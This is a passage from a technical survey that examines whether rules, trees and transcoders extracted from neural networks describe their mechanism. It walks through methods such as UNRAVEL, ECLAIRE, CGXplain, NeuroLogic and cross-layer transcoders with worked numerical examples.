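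The sepsis data contain a similar case. Each of the 50,000 documents with medical terms has a sentence about high blood sugar, so the presence of "hyperglycemia" can't separate the septic ones from the rest. Yet UNRAVEL's first rule for "septic" requires this word to have a strongly positive score. Sushil and colleagues also print a document that the network classified as non-septic, in which the same word has a negative score. The word pushes the network towards "septic" in both cases, and its score changes sign because the predicted class is different.

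The result for the network with only two rules is the most suspicious. That network was wrong on 8% of documents, or about 560 of the 7,000 used for testing. A fidelity of 99.97% means the rules disagreed with the network on only about two documents, so they must reproduce nearly all of its mistakes as well as its correct answers. It would be remarkable if two rules about ordinary words did this, but rules about scores that flip with the network's prediction could do it easily, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

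This evidence is only suggestive. A recurrent network can respond differently to "hyperglycemia" and "no hyperglycemia", so some changes of sign reflect real differences in context. The 2018 method has four classes, and with more than two classes the sign doesn't always flip. The score still depends on which class the network chose, since a word can't raise all four probabilities at once. A partial leak would fit the newsgroup results, where the rules were rarely wrong when they applied but missed many posts that lacked the right words.

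*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines methods that score features for a chosen class, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. It proves that if the chosen class is the true label, a few top-scoring features can predict it better than all the features together. This is because the methods give low scores to evidence against the chosen class, so keeping only the top-scoring features leaves that evidence out. In the paper's example, a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital could appear to have an 80% chance if the word "denies" were left out of "denies chest pain". On heart recordings, eye images and discharge notes, many of the methods selected subsets of features that predicted the label better than the full set did.

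They show that using the predicted class prevents this leak of the true label on average, but can leak the predicted class instead. Leaking the predicted class is the relevant case for rule extraction, because fidelity measures agreement with the prediction. Their leak occurs through the choice of features and the one derived above through the sign, but in both the explainer receives the class before it scores the features.

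According to *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), a program that learns to select important features can encode the class in its choice of even one feature, for instance by picking the first feature for "yes" and the second for "no". *Hide&Seek* (2026) finds leakage in two such programs, L2X and INVASE, under weaker conditions. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), researchers built explanations using only the model's predicted labels, and a benchmark meant to expose such leakage did not detect them.

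The rule also has a related practical defect, because getting the saliency scores for a new document requires running the network, which already gives the prediction that the rule is supposed to supply.

### Separating the real gain from the leak

On the sepsis data, UNRAVEL leads rules extracted without gradients by 14 to 23 points. Three controls would show how much of that lead comes from what the network learned.

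The first is the fairer test already suggested, in which all the rule sets use the same 5,000 skipgrams.

The second is to compute every gradient for one fixed class, such as "septic", whatever the network predicts. Jethani and colleagues consider this a sound use of class-based scores when someone wants to know what raises or lowers the probability of one outcome. In the loan table, C's score is then positive for everyone, so a rule learner can't use its sign. Its size still differs, 0.014 against 0.035, and UNRAVEL's five levels could capture this difference. Taking the gradient of the score s instead of the probability removes the difference, because the gradient is then 0.5 for everyone.

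The third control uses a network with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the idea that a saliency method should give different results when random weights replace a network's learned ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising just the last layer of an image network brought the rank correlation between the old and new scores close to zero. In this control, the gradients would come from the random network, but for the class that the trained network predicted. This would keep the leak and remove what the network learned. In the linear case, any nonzero random weight for C would still give a rule with 100% fidelity.

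| What the rule learner gets, for the same skipgrams | Learned gradients | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence only | no | no |
| Trained network's gradients for a fixed class | yes | no |
| Random network's gradients for the predicted class | no | yes |
| Trained network's gradients for the predicted class (the published method) | yes | yes |

If the four fidelities were 78%, 84%, 97% and 99%, the learned gradients alone would add about six points, and the leak could account for most of the rest of the gain. A low score in the third row would be harder to interpret, because a random recurrent network may give the same word different signs in different documents, which would obscure the leak. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of randomisation tests depend on the task and the data, so the comparison should cover several datasets.

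Even with a fixed class, the rules may still be uninformative. Suppose a network's score for approval is (A − B)², so that it approves people who have exactly one of the two features. Gradient times input gives A a score of 2A(A − B), which is positive only for applicants who have A and lack B. The condition "A's score is positive" therefore also depends on B, though it names only A. A simple final test is to replace each condition on a score with a condition on the feature itself, such as "A is present", and measure fidelity again.

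In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of information. Each copy learned a different decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A second language model was given ten inputs and the copy's decisions on them, with or without gradients, and wrote a rule. A third was given the rule but no gradients, and applied it to 90 new inputs. The gradients were for the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores, so they didn't depend on the prediction, and the rules were about the fields themselves.

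The table shows the averages for copies that were not trained to explain their decisions. The last column is an F1 score for naming the fields that the tree used. Relevance patching, a related method, passes importance backwards through the network by modified rules.

| Extra information | Decisions predicted correctly | Fields identified (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
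| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |

Four other methods of looking inside the model, including a tool that traces connections between its internal features, stayed within about two points of the 75.0% baseline. Gradients therefore did help, but their gain of three to five points is much smaller than UNRAVEL's. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because the models and tasks differ and ten examples are very few.

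Gradients helped far more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. For trees that used four fields, relevance patching raised the F1 score for identifying fields by almost 23 points, but accuracy in predicting decisions stayed near 60% with every method. A tree with four fields has 15 checks, and knowing which fields matter isn't enough to work out the thresholds or the order of the checks.

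## Do rules drawn from hidden layers come closer to the mechanism?

Two networks with the same outputs and gradients can have different hidden activations, so hidden layers provide evidence about the mechanism that outputs and gradients don't. In the loan example, the one-unit and two-unit networks both approve exactly the applicants who have A, but only the two-unit network has a unit that switches on for applicants with both A and B. Decompositional methods use the activations of such units to build rules. Most of these methods then rewrite the rules in terms of input features, which makes them readable but can discard the information from the hidden layers.

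### Fitting rules to every layer

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a program called ECLAIRE that works as follows:

1. It runs the training cases through the network and records the hidden activations and the predicted classes.
2. For one hidden layer, it fits rules that predict the class from that layer's activations.
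3. For each of these rules, it marks the training cases that satisfy the rule's condition.
4. It fits new rules that predict the marks from the input features.
5. It adds the new rules to the final set, with the class that the hidden-layer rule gave.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for every other hidden layer.

The final rules vote on the class of a new case, and a case that satisfies none of them gets a default class.

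Error can enter in step 2, because the hidden-layer rules only approximate the rest of the network, and again in step 4. Suppose a hidden-layer rule outputs "heart disease" when unit 3 is above 0.7 and unit 8 is at most 0.2, and 100 of 1,000 patients satisfy it. The closest rule about ordinary features might be "over 60 with high cholesterol", which misses 15 of these patients and includes 25 others. The final set contains only this rewritten rule.

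Two older programs, DeepRED and REM-D, rewrite their rules one layer at a time, so errors from each rewriting carry over to the next. They also replace each condition separately. If a rule has two conditions and each turns into ten rules about the layer below, the program has to combine them in 100 ways. ECLAIRE avoids this growth by replacing all of a rule's conditions at once, directly with rules about the input features.

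The table compares ECLAIRE with an ordinary tree learner, C5.0, fitted to the network's outputs. The number of rules is in brackets.

| Task | Fidelity, outputs only | Fidelity, ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|
| XOR (synthetic) | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0% (22) | 94.7% (48) |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (30) |
| Gamma rays | 85.4% (58) | 87.4% (396) |
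| Neutrino detection | 94.1% (151) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Letters of the alphabet | 60.3% (468) | 55.7% (1,219) |

ECLAIRE's only large gain is on XOR, where the label is "yes" if exactly one of the first two features is above one half, and the other eight features are irrelevant. C5.0, a greedy learner, found no useful first split and gave every case the same answer. A later program reached 92.4% on the same task from outputs alone, with fewer than four rules on average, so C5.0's failure doesn't show that the outputs lacked the necessary information.

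Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' explanation for ECLAIRE's gains has little to do with the network's mechanism. They compare ECLAIRE to a random forest, which gains reliability by combining trees fitted to different versions of the data, and they treat each hidden layer as another version. ECLAIRE therefore counts votes from first-layer and third-layer rules together, although in the network the third layer receives its input through the first. The letters task supports their explanation. Adding the raw input features as another "layer" raised fidelity from 55.7% to 64.7%, which is higher than the fidelity of the tree fitted to outputs alone.

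### Using hidden layers to find a surrogate's mistakes

Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (*CGXPLAIN*, 2023) designed the later program, CGXplain, to fix three faults of earlier decompositional methods. The rules those methods extract may rely on different features from those the network uses, may number in the thousands, and may change from one run to the next.

CGXplain replaces the tree learner with column generation, a technique for searching a huge set of candidate rules without listing them all. It starts with a few candidates and uses linear programming to choose the best combination, with a penalty on the number and length of the rules. From the solution it works out which new candidate would improve the score, adds it, and repeats this. The full method has five steps:

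1. Fit rules from the input features to the network's outputs.
2. Mark the training cases on which these rules disagree with the network.
3. For each hidden layer, fit rules that predict the marks from that layer's activations.
4. Replace each hidden-layer rule with the combination of input conditions that matches it best.
5. Add the result to the rule set if this raises fidelity, and otherwise discard it.

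Suppose the starting rules miss 80 of the network's "yes" cases among 1,000 patients and agree with the network on the rest. A rule about hidden unit 5 picks out 30 of the missed patients, and the closest match in ordinary features is "under 40 and diabetic". Adding "yes if under 40 and diabetic" corrects the answer for 25 patients and makes it wrong for five others, so fidelity rises from 92% to 94% and the rule stays.

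Because of step 5, the rules can't have lower fidelity on the training cases than the outputs-only rules. Step 5 also means that CGXplain discards any hidden-layer rule that doesn't improve agreement on the outputs, even if the rule describes a real step in the network.

The next table gives fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Dataset | CGXplain, outputs only | CGXplain with hidden layers | ECLAIRE |
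|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 92.4% (3.6) | 92.4% (3.6) | 91.4% (87) |
| Gamma rays | 90.4% (5.0) | 91.5% (7.4) | 87.4% (392) |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.7% (4.2) | 94.7% (5.9) | 94.7% (48) |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.1% (5.2) | 89.6% (6.8) | 89.4% (30) |
| Home-equity loans | 91.1% (3.6) | 92.4% (5.1) | 66.5%, probably 84.9% (161) |

(The paper gives ECLAIRE a fidelity of 66.5% and an accuracy of 84.9% on the home-equity data. Hemker and colleagues probably swapped the two figures, since the network itself was right only a little over 70% of the time.)

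According to the CGXplain paper, the method's fidelity is 1 to 2% higher than that of earlier methods, but on most datasets this gain comes from the version that uses only the network's outputs. Using the hidden layers adds 0 to 1.3 points. The larger improvement is in size. Counting every condition, CGXplain's rule sets are over 80% smaller than ECLAIRE's on four of the five datasets and 57% smaller on the tissue-type data.

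The hidden layers helped most on the home-equity data, where the network was least accurate, and not at all on XOR. Hemker and colleagues conclude that outputs are enough for easy tasks and that hidden layers are worth the extra computation on hard ones, but five datasets are few for such a conclusion. The XOR rules matched the true labels in 96.7% of cases but the network in only 92.4%, so they describe the task better than they describe the network. Even with the hidden layers, CGXplain found no rule that captured the network's deviations from the true labels.

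The program also gave identical rules whenever the researchers reran it on the same network and data with a different random seed. Zhou and colleagues used a harder test of stability for trees extracted from forests, drawing fresh inputs for every run.

### Measuring whether the rules use the same features

To catch surrogates that use B where the network uses A, Hemker and colleagues added a score for feature alignment. They rank the features by importance, once for the network and once for the rules, and compare the two lists with rank-biased overlap:

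overlap = (1 − p) · Σ_d p^(d−1) · A_d

Here A_d is the fraction of the first d features that the lists share, and p is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller p gives more weight to the top of the lists.

For example, suppose the loan network's ranking is A, income, age, B, and the surrogate's is B, income, age, A. With p = 0.5, the calculation is:

| Depth d | Network's first d features | Surrogate's first d features | A_d | Weight | Product |
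|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | A, income | B, income | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | A, income, age | B, income, age | 2/3 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 4 | all four | all four | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.063 |

The overlap is 0.27, while two identical lists of four features would score 0.94. A surrogate that ranked the features A, income, B, age would score 0.90, because its only mistake is near the bottom. The score therefore shows that the loan surrogate ranks the features poorly, despite its 98% fidelity.

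CGXplain's overlap with the network was 10 to 20% higher than ECLAIRE's. Hemker and colleagues compared only the version that uses hidden layers, so this result doesn't show that the hidden layers caused the gain. Column generation or having far fewer rules might also explain it.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows the network's true ranking of features. Hemker and colleagues estimated it with SHAP and LIME, averaged over many cases. LIME fits a small linear surrogate around each case, and SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by comparing outputs with and without it. Both are approximations, so a high overlap means that CGXplain's rules match other simplified accounts of the network. Both also depend only on the network's outputs, so the one-unit and two-unit loan networks would get the same ranking, and even a perfect overlap couldn't show which of them the rules describe.

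A ranking also doesn't show how features combine. "Approve if A and B" and "approve if A or B" use the same two features equally, so their rankings could match perfectly even though the rules give opposite decisions for every applicant who has only one of the features.

### Rules that match every output

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a network of ReLU units into rules that give the same class as the network for every possible input, provided that each feature takes one of a few fixed values. A ReLU unit is either off or equal to a weighted sum of its inputs. For each unit in the first layer, the program lists the feature values that switch the unit on, with the weighted sum it then outputs, and the values that switch it off. It combines these lists to describe the next layer in the same way, and continues layer by layer to the output.

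Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). If R is 1 for red tomatoes and L is 1 for medium or big ones, the network simplifies to

unit 1 = max(3R + L − 3, 0)

unit 2 = max(R + L − 1, 0)

score = unit 1 + unit 2 − 1

and the output is "ripe" when the score is at least zero.

| Tomato | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Output |
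|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |
| Red and small | 0 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |
| Red and medium or big | 1 | 1 | 1 | ripe |

The extracted rules amount to "ripe if red and not small", which is correct for all six kinds of tomato. The table also shows that the two hidden units have the same value for every tomato, so one duplicates the other, but the rules leave this out.

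A network with only unit 2 and the score 2 · unit 2 − 1 would give the same scores. Switching off unit 2 in that smaller network would make it classify every tomato as "not ripe". In the original network, switching off unit 2 would lower a ripe tomato's score from 1 to 0, which still counts as ripe. Exact conversion gives the same description of both networks, so rules can match a network's outputs perfectly without describing its mechanism. The program's intermediate lists for each hidden unit give a fuller description, but the final rules leave the units out.

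*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) describes such a conversion in its subtitle as a path to "ground truth explanations". That phrase can reasonably be applied to which outputs follow from which inputs, but the tomato example shows why it doesn't extend to the steps between them.

Exact rules are also long. Lal and Mithal tested networks with only nine hidden units, six in one layer and three in the next. They also compared a shorter list, which kept only the rules that apply to at least one training case, with a simplified TREPAN that used no invented inputs. "Mistakes" are test cases the network got wrong.

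| Dataset | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity on mistakes, short list | Fidelity on mistakes, simplified TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
| Car evaluation | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 38.5% |

The full list for income has about seven times as many rules as the training data have distinct "yes" cases. Lal and Mithal attribute part of this length to their program, which always considers the features in a fixed order and so breaks one broad rule into several narrow ones. They conclude that users can safely shorten the lists. That is reasonable for typical cases, but on the nursery data the short list matches only about half of the network's mistakes, a rough figure because the network made few.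 A developer debugging the network would care most about those mistakes and would do better to keep the full list.

### Keeping the hidden units in the rules

Extracted rules can retain the network's hidden units. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) extracts a logic program, a set of rules in which the conclusion of one can be a condition of another. It starts at the last hidden layer and fits rules that predict the output from that layer's activations. It then fits rules that predict each of their conditions from the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs.

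Their worked example is a small XOR network with two inputs, four units in the first hidden layer (h₁ to h₄) and two in the second. The table shows the activations for each pair of input values. Only one second-layer unit, k, appears in the rules.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | k | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.33 | 0.22 | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.89 | −0.23 | 1 |
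| 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.70 | −0.84 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | −0.71 | 0.92 | −0.35 | −0.54 | −0.37 | 0 |

The extracted program says:

- the output is 0 if k is at most −0.372, and otherwise 1
- k is at most −0.372 if h₂ is at most 0.223 or above 0.746
- h₂ is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0
- h₂ is above 0.746 if both inputs are 1

The rules have the form of an account of the network's steps, but those about k use only h₂, while the network computes k from a weighted sum of all four units. C5.0 could have used any of the other three instead, because each separates the cases in the table equally well. For instance, k is at most −0.372 exactly when h₁ lies between −0.8 and 0, and similar ranges work for h₃ and h₄.

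A rule fitted to hidden activations can therefore use a unit that only correlates with the one that matters, just as the surrogate in the loan example used B instead of A. The problem is easier to remedy here because the weights into k are available, so we can change h₂ alone and compute whether k crosses its threshold.

Trieu and Son then tested the method on two synthetic tasks with ten features and 1,000 cases. On the XOR task that ECLAIRE and CGXplain also used, their best program classified 94% of cases correctly, against 96.3% for a network with 128 hidden units. On a harder version that depends on three features, it got 83.4% against the network's 91.9%. They call the comparison of these accuracies "fidelity", but it doesn't measure how often the program and the network give the same answer. On the harder task, the two could disagree on anywhere from 8.5% to almost 25% of cases.

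They also scored each hidden unit by how often it appears in the program's conditions and conclusions. A few units accounted for most of the total, so they trained a new network with 10 hidden units instead of 128, and it was just as accurate (92.1%). This shows 10 units are enough for the task. To show that the other 118 units did little in the original network, they would have to switch those units off in that network.

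### Rules about a transformer's units

NeuroLogic, from Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, works on larger networks because it needs only one hidden layer at a time. For every unit and class, it searches for the threshold that best separates that class from the others:

purity = share of the class at or above the threshold + share of other cases below it

A unit that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2, and one that carries no information has a purity of about 1. The program keeps the purest units for each class and turns each into a yes/no condition. It then records which combinations of these conditions occur among cases of the class and uses a decision tree to reduce them to a short set of rules.

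Geng and colleagues applied this to DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters. They used a version that another developer had trained further to classify tweets as expressing anger, joy, optimism or sadness. They fitted a separate rule set to each layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rules | 38.9% | 43.7% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 78.9% | 80.6% |

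The layer 6 rules and the network were both 80.6% accurate, but they could still disagree on nearly 39% of tweets if their errors fell on different tweets. They probably agree on most, but this is partly because little computation remains after that layer. The 114 rules give a short description of the last step and don't show how the earlier layers produce the layer 6 activations.

The rising accuracy shows that simple thresholds can separate the emotions better in later layers. It doesn't show that the network uses the chosen units, because Geng and colleagues selected those units for how well they separate the emotions and did not switch them off to see whether the output changed.

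They did intervene on the words. To translate a condition into language, they masked one word at a time and checked whether the rule stopped applying. For the main sadness rule, the words that mattered in layers 1 and 2 were mostly common ones such as "the", "i" and "of", while in layer 6 they included "sad", "lost" and "depression". This is better evidence than a correlation between words and units, because it shows that removing the word changes the activation.

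The rules about hidden units classify as accurately as the network itself, but they lose much of their quality when translated into a word list. The word list detected sad tweets with an F1 score of 0.499, which is modest, though higher than the 0.297 scored by a standard emotion dictionary.

On four small benchmarks, NeuroLogic's fidelity was between 90.3% and 92.7%, close to CGXplain's, and it took 1 to 17 seconds, compared with 9 to 463 for CGXplain. The paper also reports much shorter rules, with an average length of 2.7 against CGXplain's 27.8 on the tissue-type data. However, the 27.8 appears to be the total number of conditions in CGXplain's whole rule set, which would be about five conditions for each of its 5.2 rules.

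### Grouping inputs by activation pattern

Each pattern of on and off units in a ReLU network has its own linear formula. A list of these patterns and formulas could in principle describe the network exactly, but a deep network may have a different pattern for almost every case.

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) train a student network with a single wide hidden layer to copy the original network, because the student's patterns are simpler. They then cluster similar patterns into 10 to 150 groups, depending on the dataset, and fit one linear model per group. They use another linear model to explain which features put a case in its group.

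| Dataset (measure) | Original network | Student | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals (error) | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 |
| California house prices (error) | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 |
| Forest type (AUC) | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 |

REALM outperformed the other readable models in Cheng and colleagues' comparison, but it has weaknesses as an explanation of the original network. Its patterns come from the student network, whose hidden layer need not resemble the original's even if their outputs match. The linear models are fitted mainly to the true labels, and they use the original network's outputs only for invented cases added to small groups.

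If one model's root-mean-square error is 142.3 rentals per hour and another's is 89.5 on the same cases, their predictions must also differ substantially, with a root-mean-square difference of at least 142.3 − 89.5 = 52.8 rentals per hour.

The models are also harder to read than one might expect of linear models. The model for the largest group used all eight features for house prices and all 54 for forest types. For house prices there were up to 150 linear models, and the effect of a house's age was positive in some groups and negative in others.

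### A proof that hidden layers can help

These experiments show small or uncertain gains from hidden layers. A theoretical result gives a stronger reason to use them. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks how hard it is to find a decision tree that matches a network when such a tree exists. With queries alone, the problem is NP-hard. (If the network depends on only a few features, queries are enough to find them quickly.)

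He then assumes that the network represents the tree's intermediate steps in a simple way. Let φ(x) be the list of all hidden activations for input x, and let S be the checks along a path that starts at the root of the tree. AND_S(x) is 1 if x passes all of these checks and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that every such path has a list of weights w_S with

w_S · φ(x) = AND_S(x) for all x, and ‖w_S‖ ≤ τ

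In words, a weighted sum of hidden activations, with weights that aren't too large, shows whether an input has followed a given path through the tree. Many studies have found that trained networks represent meaningful properties in this linear way, but whether a particular network does so for a particular tree has to be tested.

The algorithm starts with the empty path and extends it one check at a time. After each extension, it tests whether any weighted sum of activations can predict which inputs pass all the checks so far, and drops the path if none can. A network can't represent too many unrelated paths with small weights, so the number of surviving paths stays manageable. The algorithm then assembles the best tree from these paths.

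Boix-Adserà proves that, with high probability, this method finds a tree with any desired fidelity. When the yes/no features are independent fair coin flips, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and the other parameters. For other input distributions, it also grows with 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree, so the method is fast only for shallow trees. He also used it to recover trees from deep networks he had trained on data labelled by a tree. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to problems on graphs, with a separate tree for each vertex.

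The theorem is about finding a tree whose outputs match the network's, so it doesn't guarantee a description of the mechanism. But the test in the search stage gives evidence about the mechanism, as the two loan networks show. The one-unit network has a unit for A, and no weighted sum of that unit and a constant can give "A and B", so the search would keep the path "A" and drop "A and B". In the two-unit network, unit 1 is on exactly when A and B are both 1, so the search would keep both paths. The search would therefore distinguish two networks that can't be told apart by any number of queries or gradients. Yet the finished tree would be "approve if A" in both cases, because that shorter tree already matches every output.

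Someone who wants to know the mechanism should therefore look at the surviving paths as well as the tree, though even the paths can mislead. If an engineer gives the one-unit network an extra unit that switches on when B is 1, and sets that unit's weight to the output to zero, a weighted sum of activations can reveal B. The search would then keep the path "B", although B has no effect on any decision. The test shows what information the hidden layers contain, but to find out whether the network uses it, the engineer has to change the unit's activation and see whether the output changes.

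## Does the same gap appear when parts inside a language model are replaced?

Researchers who study the inside of language models also use surrogates, but each one copies a single layer instead of the whole network. The usual kind, a transcoder, can reproduce a layer's output while computing it differently.

A language model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers carry information from one word to another. MLP layers then process the information at each word with thousands of hidden units, usually called neurons. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that later layers take as input. As in other networks, single neurons are hard to interpret.

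A transcoder takes the same input x as an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output y, using a larger set of units called features:

a = max(W_in · x − b, 0)

ŷ = W_out · a

W_in and W_out are tables of weights, b is a list of cutoffs, and a lists how active each feature is. Training minimises

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (a penalty on active features)

The penalty leaves only a few features active for any one word, and many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the word *digital*".

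The first term is a fidelity score for one layer on a sample of inputs, and the penalty limits complexity, as a cap on tree size does. As with rules, the transcoder may compute a different function that agrees with the layer on the sample, or the same function by different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this concern mechanistic faithfulness and expects the possible divergence to be limited, because a set of transcoders has to match the model's internal state after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory must match after every step are probably the same program.

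### A toy layer and a repeated input

Olah's toy layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list by applying the two-unit network from the earlier example to each one. A transcoder trained on lists where each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1 recovers the layer's own units almost exactly.

Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the data. The new transcoder had an extra "datapoint feature" that recognises p as a whole and outputs p. With convenient numbers, its activation is

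max(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, 0)

and it adds this value to each of the first three outputs. At p the activation is 1, so the outputs are correct. The layer's own solution needs three active units at p and the datapoint feature needs only one, which lowers the penalty. The transcoder's features for the three separate numbers shift so that they stay off at p.

| First three inputs | Layer's output | Datapoint feature's output |
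|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

Someone who read this transcoder would conclude that the model had memorised p, although the layer treats p like any other input. Real models do memorise some text, so such a feature can also be correct. In Olah's tests, how strongly the false feature formed depended on the product of p's frequency and the penalty's strength.

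### Matching Jacobians

The second row of the table shows that the two computations respond differently to a small change. The Jacobian records all such responses. At p, its entries for the first three numbers are:

| Output | Layer: effect of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Datapoint feature: effect of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds the squared differences between the two tables to the training objective:

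‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

Six entries differ by 1, so the penalty here is 6. A real layer has far too many entries to compare at every step, so Olah picks a random direction v and compares only the changes along it:

K · ‖J_layer · v − J_transcoder · v‖²

With a suitable constant K, this equals the full penalty on average. In the example, moving x₁ alone gives a squared difference of 2, because the changes in y₂ and y₃ are each off by 1. Moving x₂ or x₃ alone also gives 2, so the average is 2, and multiplying it by K = 3 gives the full penalty of 6.

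With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, though the features for the three numbers still differed slightly from the layer's own units. Olah presents the result as preliminary and describes two problems. Training can produce features that have large weights but are barely active, so they change the Jacobian a lot while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian contains one strong effect and nine weak side effects, and a readable transcoder should leave out the side effects.

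Like any use of gradients, Jacobian matching can't distinguish two procedures that compute the same function. It helps with the datapoint feature because that feature computes a different function near p.

### Skipping a step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the model's state at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLP layers with these features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of test cases. The test included only cases in which the original predicted the right word with less than 80% confidence.

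Cross-layer features give shorter explanations. A model may repeat nearly the same feature in layer after layer to keep it strong, and per-layer transcoders show every repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they show a seven-step chain through Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduces to features in the first layer. But the per-layer version also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version does not show. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the cross-layer explanation is unfaithful if these features also reinforce each other in the original model.

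*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this problem on a model with a known circuit, meaning the set of internal parts and connections that carry out a task. The researchers set the weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

e = max(a − b − 1, 0), f = max(b − a − 1, 0)

g = max(c − d − 1, 0), h = max(d − c − 1, 0)

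The second layer has one:

i = max(e + f + g + h − 1, 0)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If c and d also differ, the sum is 2 and i is 1. If only one pair differs, i is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features. Four of them detect the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and write i directly, and the other four detect that one of the pairs matches. The transcoder is a lookup table from a, b, c and d to the answer, while the model first computes e to h and then combines them. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model did keep the second step.

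The outputs match on all 16 inputs, but blocking the connection between the layers reveals the difference. The original model then fails to compute i, even though the transcoder's circuit doesn't use that connection.

The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It grows with the geometric length of all of a feature's output weights, taken as a single vector. A feature that writes to four layers with a length of 1 each has a total length of √4 = 2, while four separate features of the same strength would have lengths adding up to 4. Once a first-layer feature is active, having it write to later layers as well therefore adds little to the penalty. One proposed remedy is to penalize each layer's output weights separately.

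The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, explanations based on a cross-layer transcoder traced nearly all of the predicted word's score to the first two layers, while those based on per-layer transcoders spread it evenly across layers.

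The two tools also gave different accounts of how Gemma completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer transcoders showed general features for present-tense verbs working together with features for words about selling. The cross-layer transcoder showed little besides memorised text. When the researchers weakened the verb features inside the model, its prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". The same thing happened with a licence they had made up, so the model probably has a general step that is missing from the cross-layer account. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the per-layer account could be wrong in other ways.

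### Jacobians of trained transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how well ordinary transcoders match the Jacobians of real layers. They scored the match by the cosine similarity between the two tables, which is 1 when the patterns of effects are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The two small tables for Olah's example would score 0.58.

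They divided the transcoder's features into two groups. "Neuron features" have input and output weights that closely match those of a single neuron in the original layer, and the rest don't. The results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B were:

| Features included | Similarity to the layer's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All features | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other features | about 0.05 |

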